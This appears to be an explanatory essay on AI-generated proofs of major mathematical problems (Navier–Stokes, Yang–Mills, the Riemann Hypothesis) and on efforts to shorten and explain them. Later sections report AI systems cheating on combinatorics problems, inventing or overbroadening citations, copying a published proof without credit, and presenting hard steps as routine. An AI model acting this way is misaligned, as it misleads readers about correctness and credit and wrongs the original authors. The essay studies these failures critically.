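The cancellation fails in a ring around the core, where the vortex has to join a calmer outer flow. The agents solved this by adding small ripples, which the manuscript calls pulses. The ripples' velocities average to zero around the ring, but the products of those velocities don't, just as −1 and 1 average to 0 while their squares average to 1. If fluid moving outward rotates slightly faster than its surroundings, and fluid moving inward slightly slower, both movements carry angular momentum outward.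 The agents chose ripples that moved momentum to where the vortex needed it, without an infinite outside force. A tiny push starts each ripple, which grows by taking energy from the surrounding flow until viscosity damps it.

Other mathematicians soon began to work out how much the proof depends on the force. In September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, identified two features of OpenAI's flow. Its averaged velocity grows no faster than certain limits allow, and its core is perfectly symmetric about the axis. They proved that a flow with both features can't break down if the force is analytic and stays suitably bounded. Being analytic is stricter than being smooth, because an analytic function's values in one small region determine it everywhere else.

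Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the force is analytic, the velocity is also analytic at every moment before the breakdown.
2. The core is symmetric, so the whole flow must be symmetric too.
3. This leaves no room for the ripples, which are not symmetric.
4. A symmetric flow within the given limits stays smooth.

Because a force of zero is analytic, mathematicians can't turn OpenAI's flow into an unforced breakdown by removing the force unless they also give up one of the two features. A different design might still work. Constantin and colleagues had not verified OpenAI's proof. They took the properties they needed from statements in the manuscript, and their own theorem holds whether or not OpenAI's proof does. Specialists could learn something from the result before anyone had digested it.

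### The first readers

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the release, mathematicians said they had learned very little from the proof. They generally believed the proof because the Lean code compiled. But James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said it "is not written for humans". He could not tell which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. He thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

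Four pages of the manuscript describe the vortex and ripples in words, and an 18-page outline follows before the detailed construction starts on page 24. The opening gives a patient outsider the general idea, but a specialist who wants to reuse the method also needs to know which of the later choices were necessary and why.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He was also a competitor who had spent a year working on the same problem with Alpöge, with help from AI. They had found a breakdown for the Euler equations, the version without viscosity, using a smooth force. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish early, and that his own paper wasn't well written either, although its introduction contained the key ideas.

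In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) recounts that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his work to Tao in a half-hour phone call, much as Thurston's specialists could explain a proof to each other in minutes. But mathematicians had nobody to call about OpenAI's proof. When Gamburd wrote his essay, not long after the release, no human had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof or its 616,000 lines of Lean code.

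On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the problem had mattered for "the human understanding behind it" as well as for the answer. Tao made a similar point in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026), comparing AI solutions to machines that lift weights for people at the gym. The comparison is fair for someone who only reads the answer, but a mathematician who reconstructs the argument still gets much of the benefit, though less practice at finding a proof alone.

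Later in September, OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, to help it review and share results. OpenAI said the group would not advise on how fast it pursued new results, so the group might reduce the time each result takes to understand but has no say in how many OpenAI produces.

### Lei and Ren's version

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University started the rewriting that Gómez-Serrano wanted. They published the first part of their account in September and the second in November. The two parts total about 280 pages, roughly 1.7 times the length of OpenAI's manuscript. Perelman's expositors had to expand his papers much more, because he had left out more steps.

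Part I covers the vortex without the ripples. Lei and Ren wanted to show how the vortex's pieces determine one another. They first write down a simple temporary flow and extend it outward. This fixes the pressure along the axis, and they then build a new core to match it. They divide the flow into about a dozen numbered zones, each with its own role, and track five integrals, called moments, which must take the right values for the cancellation to fail only in the ring.

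Their main addition is a simpler, linear model of the core. It explains choices that could otherwise look arbitrary, such as the vertical speed of the fluid on the axis, 4Z + j, where Z is the rescaled height and j is a small upward bias. OpenAI's manuscript gives the physical reason for the bias. In a perfectly symmetric vortex, both mechanisms that amplify the ripples would fail at the same height, halfway up. The bias makes them fail at different heights, so that one can help where the other fails. The linear model lets a reader follow this reasoning into the calculations.

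A reader can start with Part II, which covers the ripples, because Lei and Ren list the vortex properties they need and rely on nothing else from Part I. Two specialists could therefore each study one half and explain it to the other.

The second part also explains why the vortex needs such careful design. A ripple of size a transports an amount of momentum proportional to a², which can't be negative. Lei and Ren use two families of ripples that transport momentum in different directions. Combining the two families can supply momentum in any direction within the wedge between them, which Lei and Ren call a cone, but not outside it. The vortex has to be shaped so that the momentum it lacks always falls inside the cone.

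Later corrections may point outside it. Lei and Ren handle these by adding a much smaller ripple of size b, in step with the first:

(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

The size b can be negative, so the middle term can raise or lower the total. If a is 1 and b is −0.1, the total falls from 1 to 0.81. The middle term contributes −0.2, and the remaining 0.01 is a small error for the next round to correct. Repeating this makes the errors as small as the proof requires.

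Lei and Ren also simplified two of OpenAI's steps. Their first ripples match all of the missing momentum, while those in OpenAI's proof match only its leading part. They also rebuild the pressure just once in each round of corrections, at the end, while OpenAI's proof rebuilds it at intermediate points.

In both parts, the two mathematicians say they claim no original mathematical contribution. They introduced a new model, changed the proof and reorganised it so that people can learn the halves separately, which is much of what Olah and Carter mean by distillation. They are honest about who found the theorem, but their disclaimer also shows how narrowly mathematicians still define a contribution. The description "readable and accessible" is their own, so other specialists still have to judge how far they succeeded.

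Lei and Ren wrote a 280-page exposition within about two months, even though most mathematicians already accepted the theorem because of its formal proof in Lean. There may be no one willing to do the same for less famous theorems.

Gamburd quotes a test for AI proofs that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had proposed in August. The methods should be new and surprising, but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Mathematicians can hardly apply this test to OpenAI's proof until somebody has reworked it, and Lei and Ren's version gives them a better basis for trying. The cone and the two-way correction seem natural once explained, but the dozen zones and five moments still look engineered.

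### Hundreds of papers and a withheld proof

On 6 October, before mathematicians had finished studying the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI released its 722 papers. By Buzzard's count of the Lean code, at least 430 of them had no machine-checked theorem. Anyone who studies one of those has to check and explain it at the same time, as Perelman's expositors did.

Three more results followed on 26 October. OpenAI published its model's output for two of them. One was a proof, in every number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn around. The other was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms. To solve the Millennium Prize problem, mathematicians must prove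 that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof and instead gave it to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists.

Mathematicians criticised this secrecy at a Royal Society meeting in London three days later. Buzzard told them that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's own advisory group also called for the immediate release of the proof, according to the post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* by Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University. OpenAI's timetable, which Woit quotes, says that its models had written the prose proof by 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes release, and that the company then waited for the Lean version, which was ready on 16 October.

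On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. After checking that the Lean code matched the problem, it published the code, about a million lines, but not the prose proof. Members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released the prose later that month, acknowledging the controversy but defending the delay as a way to check an important claim before distributing it.

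The committee's concern was reasonable, because publishing a proof doesn't make it understandable. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been posting their own Yang–Mills work openly, but Woit still called their four-dimensional proof useless because it consisted of tens of thousands of unchecked pages. But the committee's delay was too short for anyone to understand OpenAI's proof. If a specialist can work through 15 to 20 pages a day, its 1,147 pages would take about three months.

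OpenAI had publicised the claim while outsiders couldn't examine the evidence. Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this let a misleading claim spread. The official problem statement excludes proofs of "weak-existence (compactness)" unless they also establish further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit but establishes little about that limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind the problem statement excludes. Experts could settle the objection by comparing the Lean statement with the official one.

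Woit is a fierce critic, but others who know the problem well were more positive. Arthur Jaffe, who had argued with Thurston about written proofs in 1994, wrote the problem statement with the physicist Edward Witten and sat on the committee that approved the result. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Checking the proof in Lean can't resolve this disagreement, because it concerns what the theorem means.

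OpenAI had also announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles. When the manuscript came out, Woit raised a second objection in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, pointing out that the theory had no Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass in the Standard Model. Physicists could have raised this in October if the manuscript had not been kept secret.

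Withholding the prose also didn't stop others from producing more of it. According to Woit, within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it back into long written proofs.

Earlier research debt may also have delayed the Yang–Mills proof, which builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious fatal obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the field mainly lacked people who could continue the work. A clearer account of Balaban's methods might have produced some of them, although the methods may have been too hard for most people even if explained well.

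### Who gets credit for digesting a proof?

Journal papers used to announce a result, identify who found it and show that its author understood it. Gamburd observes that nobody needed to separate these functions while a human had to understand a deep theorem to prove it. Now that AI systems can supply a theorem without a human having to understand it first, somebody else can earn the credit for understanding it.

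For *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 open problems in algebraic combinatorics, which studies algebraic formulas by finding objects that the formulas count. OpenAI's internal models produced proposed solutions to 21. The mathematicians consider ten of these genuine and found that at least four relied on some form of cheating. They say the AI-written material is poorly written and needs substantial work before people can understand it.

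One of their solved examples shows why a correct answer may be worthless here. On a 3 × 3 grid, five paths of a certain type run from one corner to the opposite one without dropping below the diagonal. The polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³ sorts them into groups of one, two, one and one, numbered 0 to 3. A good solution is a natural rule that gives each path its number, such as counting the whole squares between the path and the diagonal. But a program could also assign the numbers arbitrarily in the required quantities. Lean could confirm that the totals are right for every grid size, but nobody would learn why the polynomial counts paths.

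Cainelli and colleagues propose sharing the AI solutions with researchers who want to digest them. Each group would announce which result it was working on to avoid duplicated effort, much as the Mathlib community coordinates its projects. The group would establish which ideas are new, write the paper, disclose that an AI system found the result, and present it at conferences. Other mathematicians would wait for the group to finish this work before building on the result. Cainelli and colleagues want mathematicians to give more credit for choosing good problems and for digesting the answers, and distinguish both from the work of the company that trained the model.

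Tracing where a proof's ideas came from gives credit and helps readers understand the proof. Buckmaster insists that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit for the key ideas behind forced breakdowns, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's manuscript doesn't mention them in its section on earlier work or explain how its approach differs from theirs. Lei and Ren do both. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build up finer and finer layers of oscillation, each amplified by the flow constructed so far, whereas OpenAI's ripples repair a vortex that is already collapsing.

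Bessis thought people lacked a reason to clean up work that an AI system had finished first, and the proposal would give them one. A young mathematician could build a reputation by explaining a theorem if hiring committees counted the paper and the talks. Cainelli and colleagues admit they can't dictate how others give credit.

Their plan for sharing results is harder to defend after the Yang–Mills dispute. They don't want to flood the literature with bad papers, but if they send the solutions only to interested researchers, someone has to decide who counts as interested. OpenAI's committee faced complaints about a similar restriction. A public archive, separate from the normal literature and marked as undigested, would avoid both problems. Anyone could inspect the evidence, and groups could still claim results to work on.

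Even with a fair system of credit, the work needs enough people to do it. A small field can handle ten combinatorics solutions, but if each of the 722 October papers needed two people for two months, the whole set would take about 240 person-years.

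## Can an AI system shorten and explain its own proof?

Mathematicians could understand AI-generated proofs faster if AI systems helped shorten and explain them. The best test of this so far is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. Within two weeks, people working with Claude and other AI systems had made the proof far shorter and written several long explanations of it.

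Alpöge's original consists of 175,187 files of Lean code. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in them and no comments, as Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The five main results are the Riemann Hypothesis and four versions of it for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge has not proved the broader claim, about many more functions, that mathematicians often call the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis".

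### What the machines have confirmed

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran four checks on the original and had finished them by 21 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results:

1. Every file compiled without errors.
2. The five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an unproved assumption.
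3. Lean's own kernel accepted every file.
4. Nanoda, a kernel that other programmers wrote independently, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the five theorems depend.

Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran similar checks and found no errors either. Nanoda accepted the proof in less than half an hour on his system, and con-leche, another independent checker, took just over three minutes (times from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*). Dozens of other people rebuilt the library and got an identical proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*.

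There is also good evidence that the code proves the right theorem. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. Maier adds that the proof also yields Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

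e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. If Mathlib's statement had been subtly wrong, this familiar consequence would probably not have followed from it.

The slowest checks of the original were still running on 22 November, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognised the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains that the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Somebody will probably have to write the proof up as an article before the two years can start. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC in early December that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize and that its rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann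 Hypothesis* (2026)).

### Changing the proof but not the theorem

Rewriting a prose proof may introduce a mistake, and a specialist has to read the new version to find it. A formal proof is much safer to rewrite because the rewriter can keep the theorem statements fixed, change anything else and run the checker again. If the new version fails, the old one is still available.

The Lean developers have built a tool called Comparator for situations like this, in which the target theorem is fixed and "a human or AI supplies the proof" (Rute, 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?*). The user supplies two files and a list of permitted axioms. The first file, called the challenge, states the theorems and can leave their proofs blank, and the second contains the full proofs. Comparator checks that the statements in the two files match and that the proofs use only the permitted axioms, then runs the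 kernel. The instructions are on Reservoir, Lean's public package index.

The definitions behind a statement have to stay fixed too. If somebody redefined "prime" to mean "odd", a theorem about primes would become a theorem about odd numbers, even though its wording stayed the same. According to the notes for another Lean tool on Reservoir, changing a definition changes the meaning of every statement that names it, but a proof that merely uses the definition just has to be rebuilt.

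The simplest way to shorten a proof is to delete what it doesn't use. Here is a longer proof that a + b equals b + a:

```
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  have h : a + 0 = a := Nat.add_zero a
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The second line proves that a + 0 equals a. The third line never uses this fact, so a program can safely remove the second line. Axiom Math's *simplify theorems* documents a tool that makes such deletions by fixed rules. But an outside attempt to delete unused code from Alpöge's library shortened it by only about 8%, and no shortened version passed the checks.

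Deleting unused steps does little to shorten a proof that takes a roundabout route. Suppose a proof works out 8 × 5 by adding eight fives one at a time. Each addition uses the result of the previous one, so a program that looks for unused steps will find none. Someone who knows how to multiply can replace all the additions with one line.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic took this second approach, rewriting the library with Claude. On 25 November they posted a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original.

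Root.cz reports that the compact edition is 99.6% shorter than the original, but this percentage compares two kinds of line count. The compact edition's 76,000 lines exclude comments and blank lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), while the original's 17.4 million appear to include them. The error is probably small, because the file counts differ by a similar factor. Rubinstein's checks covered 175,187 files in the original and 794 in the compact edition, a factor of about 220, compared with about 230 for the line counts. By the same rough count, the readable edition is about 58 times shorter than the original.

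These factors are less impressive than they look because the original contained so much unnecessary code. Alpöge wrote on X that his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that he should have cleaned it up. A proof that had already been tidied would have much less to remove. Sernau's team also shares the credit with Claude, so we can't tell how far Claude would have got without them.

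Still, the compact edition has already been useful. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks on 26 November, including a Comparator run in which six kernels accepted it after five hours. His computers didn't allow the sandbox that normally isolates such a run, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. Because the statements are identical, these results would establish the Riemann Hypothesis even if someone found a flaw in the original proof.

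### Training a model to shorten proofs

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to simplify proofs. The model proposes simpler versions of a proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model learns from those that pass, so nobody has to write example simplifications. Once trained, the model is applied repeatedly to its own shortened proofs. It cut the length of AI-generated proofs by 87% on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and by 57% on problems from the Putnam, a university competition. It shortened another AI system's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 49%. The reductions may shrink as problems get harder, but the proofs also came from different systems, some of which may have included more unnecessary steps than others.

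An earlier version of the paper *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes an attempt to repair proposed simplifications that didn't compile. Another model fixed them using Lean's error messages. The repairs worked, but the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Repeatedly shortening proofs without this repair step gave the best results.

Gu and colleagues point out that long formal proofs are hard for people to understand. However, besides brevity, they report two benefits, neither of which depends on a person understanding the proof. Lean checks the shorter proofs faster, and the shorter proofs make better training data. In the 2025 version, a model trained on shortened proofs did 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

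Training a model to make proofs as short as possible could even make them harder to understand. Lean accepts this proof of the same theorem:

`theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by omega`

The command `omega` runs a built-in procedure that settles simple arithmetic statements. A proof from first principles would take several lines, building the numbers up one at a time to show why the order of addition doesn't matter. The `omega` version is shorter because a program works out the argument, which the reader never sees.

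### A simplification that changed the theorem

Keeping a theorem fixed also rules out some good simplifications. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, the fluid paper whose authors had to simplify Claude's proof, includes one. It studies a fluid of uneven density seeping through a porous material, such as sand. Claude's overcomplicated proof was set on an infinite plane and stayed close to the structure of an earlier proof. Alpöge and his co-authors, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, simplified it by moving the problem to a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined.

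On the torus, they could start from an especially simple case. Suppose the density θ varies in a regular wave. The fluid then moves along the crests of the wave, where the density is constant. In symbols, the velocity u is at right angles to the density's gradient, so

u · ∇θ = 0

and the wave doesn't change. The authors localise this wave and add ever finer ones, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did. They also smooth the whole flow before adding each new wave and absorb the resulting error into the outside force. Ideas from a different part of fluid mathematics inspired some of their simplifications.

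A program that had to preserve the first theorem couldn't have made this change, because a result on the torus is a different theorem. Sernau's team also had to keep its five final statements, but it could change any of the thousands of intermediate ones, and a good choice of lemma often simplifies a proof as much as a change of setting does. Alpöge and his co-authors used AI models to shorten drafts and keep track of constants, so their paper isn't evidence that AI can't simplify proofs. It does suggest that readers of Claude's first proof could have learned a more complicated argument than they needed.

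### The first explanations

Even the readable edition is code, but several texts discuss the proof in ordinary mathematical language, including two very long ones from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki and a project called rh-lean-roadmap.

| Text | Length | What it lets a mathematician do |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's note | 4 pages | See which earlier method inspired the proof |
| Rubinstein's short guide | 15 steps | Follow the overall strategy |
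| Rubinstein's draft | 265 pages | Check how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, and study the simplest case |
| Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | Follow the argument step by step and compare it with the code |
| The rh-lean-roadmap exposition | 1,687 pages | The same, at greater length |

Alpöge traces the proof to a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem about equations in finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones. If someone can build such a polynomial with a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge replaces them with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function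 with another. He credits Claude with crucial steps, including working out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his description of Claude's part comes from a machine-written summary, and that he warned it "might make zero sense".

Rubinstein's short guide gives a clearer idea of why such an argument might work. As Root.cz describes it, the proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and these two properties conflict. Number theorists know the principle from simpler cases. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if its size is less than a million, it must be zero. In the Riemann proof, the conflict leads to bounds involving the exponent 1/2. The same exponent appears in the hypothesis's best-known consequence,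 that the number of primes up to x differs from its expected value by little more than √x.

A number theorist could learn the strategy from the guide and recognise familiar tools, such as elliptic curves. But she couldn't check the proof from 15 steps, or tell which of its complications are necessary.

Rubinstein's draft, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, goes much further. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the upper bound, which is the hard part, to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also lists the facts it takes from the Lean code and what remains to be written up.

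A computer has checked a complete proof of the theorem, so these thirteen hypotheses don't put it back in doubt. They show where the explanation is still missing, and a specialist may be able to work on one of them without mastering the others. But the hypotheses are in ordinary mathematical language, so somebody has to check that each one corresponds to something the Lean code proves.

The first version of the draft, from 21 November, had 164 pages. The next day's version had 265, partly because Rubinstein had added a full worked example of the simplest case, which comes from a curve shaped like a figure eight. He had also added a survey of the published results that the Lean proof uses. Both additions help readers connect the proof to things they can calculate or already know.

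The two longest expositions include the central argument instead of assuming it as thirteen hypotheses, but AI systems produced much of the text. A University of Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to write another account of the whole proof in a few days. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says the team used a large amount of AI, tools it had built for mathematics, and "some understanding" of the relevant mathematics. He considers the clearer logical structure more important than the translation into ordinary language. If he is right, the team did some real distillation, but other number theorists will have to confirm that the structure is clearer.

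### Has anyone read the argument through?

The AI system apparently could not do this by early December. Humans had not fully reviewed the two longest expositions when Root.cz wrote about them. According to IBTimes Australia's account of the BBC interviews, James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

We can learn little from this about the quality of the expositions, because there hadn't been enough time to read them. At 15 to 20 pages a day, a specialist would need 58 to 77 working days to read Naskręcki's version, up to 112 for the longest one, and about three weeks for Rubinstein's draft.

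Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London predicted that mathematicians working together could get a readable version of the proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000 (HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*). The existing expositions are already well below 10,000 pages and not far above 1,000. They reached that length before anyone had understood the whole argument, which suggests that page count is a poor measure of progress.

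### A shorter proof and an understood one

Removing waste from a proof helps both computers and people. Nobody could have studied 17 million lines of code, and shorter code helps even readers who never look at it, because the people who explain it have less to work through. But once the waste is gone, making a proof clearer can mean making it longer. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, and Rubinstein's draft grew by more than half in a day as it became more helpful.

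Length is also much easier to measure than understanding. A program can count the lines of a proof and confirm that it is still valid, so an AI system can try thousands of changes and keep those that shorten the proof without breaking it. It has no comparable way to check whether a new lemma makes the argument clearer. Sernau's team calls its longer edition readable, but an unreadable edition could have passed the same checks.

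Mathematicians have traditionally shown that they understand a proof by extending it. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's release, Axiom Math announced that it had extended his method to another family of functions, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. An independent check found that the code compiles but takes three outside results as axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems they are supposed to represent.

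Even if the extension is correct, it is weaker evidence of understanding than it would have been a few years ago. AI tools may now let people adapt a proof they only partly follow, just as Alpöge could release one. A harder test would be to ask a mathematician to predict, before running any code, which other functions the method should work for and where it will fail. Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route, Hindustan Times reports. To find that route, a person or an AI system would have to work out which parts of the proof matter, which isn't clear just from having 76,000 valid lines.

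## How faithful are explanations written by AI systems?

AI systems wrote much of the two longest accounts of the Riemann proof, and those accounts are useful only if they describe the Lean code's argument correctly. An explanation is faithful if it conveys the original result without false additions, distortions or misleading omissions. Most readers can't easily judge this, because they turn to an explanation to avoid reading the original.

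### Six kinds of error

Some of the best evidence comes from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. Contributors supply research problems that they have solved but not published, AI systems attempt them, and experts referee the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 solutions that four AI systems produced for ten problems. The solutions are new proofs rather than explanations of existing ones, but they also describe earlier papers and indicate which steps are routine, often incorrectly.

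The most obvious kind of error is a false statement. On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed to one of Guth's papers a theorem that the paper does not contain. The supposed theorem was essentially the one the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial.

A claim can also be broader than the evidence for it. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 men over 60. A summary that reads "the drug lowers blood pressure" contains no invented fact, but a doctor who relied on it might prescribe the drug to young women, who were not in the trial.

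In mathematics, a claim usually becomes too broad because a condition is left out. One First Proof problem asked whether a randomly disturbed equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a published result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that exceptions may exist but have probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem, so omitting "almost" hid the gap in the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble spotting it.

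Missing credit misleads readers about where ideas come from. Three of the systems solved Richard Schwartz's problem about Möbius bands by adapting a proof he had already published. One of them was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls AI models many times and checks their work) built mainly by academics in Zurich and Aarhus. Parts of its solution followed Schwartz's paper line by line and reused his labels B, T, D and H, but it never cited him. This was unfair to Schwartz and left readers unaware that a fuller account existed.

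An explanation can also make a hard step look easy. The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, generally lucid and readable. But it covered easy material at length and the crucial step in one vague paragraph, where it wrongly presented the step as following from standard arguments. Tao points out that human authors usually leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Polished AI prose can remove these signs. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain in frustrated notes, but he learned Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers.

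Finally, the prose may not match the argument that experts or a computer have checked. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem in computability theory was correct, but one referee called its overview of the strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". No step of the proof depended on the overview, but the mistake would mislead anyone who read only the overview, which is the part a busy reader is most likely to choose.

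### How common the errors are

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases.

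These models are all more than a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, so we can't assume their successors have improved. The researchers suggest lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

First Proof's two most recent rounds are more informative about current systems' mathematical writing. In the earlier of the two, the editors judged 5 of the 39 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected the other 19. The first two groups, 17 solutions in all, counted as passes.

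A pass was weak evidence of a good explanation, because the editors told referees to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least the "minor revisions" grade, however bad its writing or citations. The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed. They found one of the essentially flawless proofs hard to check because its technical steps were tangled and unmotivated. Another followed the same strategy as the human solution but, in one referee's words, "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

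So a solution could be correct but hard to learn from, like these two, or readable but wrong, like the one about matroids. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao said that a terrible mathematician would normally also be a terrible writer who emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." The First Proof examples fit this, although the signal may only be weaker, since the two solutions to a topology problem that referees considered closest to a mathematician's writing were both correct.

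First Proof tested newer systems in October, and its *Third Batch* (2026) describes a better way to measure explanations. About 30 experts gave solutions separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had written each one. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to pass.

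The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, with a new version of ProofCouncil that relied mainly on Astra. The figures come from a press release by First Proof (2026).

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solutions with adequate citations | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Cost of the whole test | $36 | $1,888 |

ProofCouncil's extra work improved both correctness and citation, but cost about 52 times as much. ProofCouncil's explanations were much less reliable than its mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that only four of its solutions received full marks for exposition, and First Proof found that about a third had negative average scores. A group that uses the best of these systems should therefore expect poor explanations of some correct proofs.

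The October results replace the earlier ones as a guide to current systems. First Proof says that the leading models now cite the literature substantially better. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

The new scoring also gave systems a reason to leave problems blank, since a blank scored zero and a wrong solution could lose marks. Siege, Anthropic's entry, used Claude Opus 5.5 and declined to answer five of the ten problems. Readers waste less time on wrong proofs if a system can decline when it is unsure, but only three of the five answers Siege submitted passed.

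First Proof didn't measure how often prose and Lean code disagree. As a rough guide, Kevin Buzzard found that for OpenAI's October papers, the code did not state the paper's main theorem in about 13% of cases. A paper and its code can also disagree by proving the same theorem in different ways.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that this had happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. They begin with a school-level example. For every x ≥ −1,

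x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

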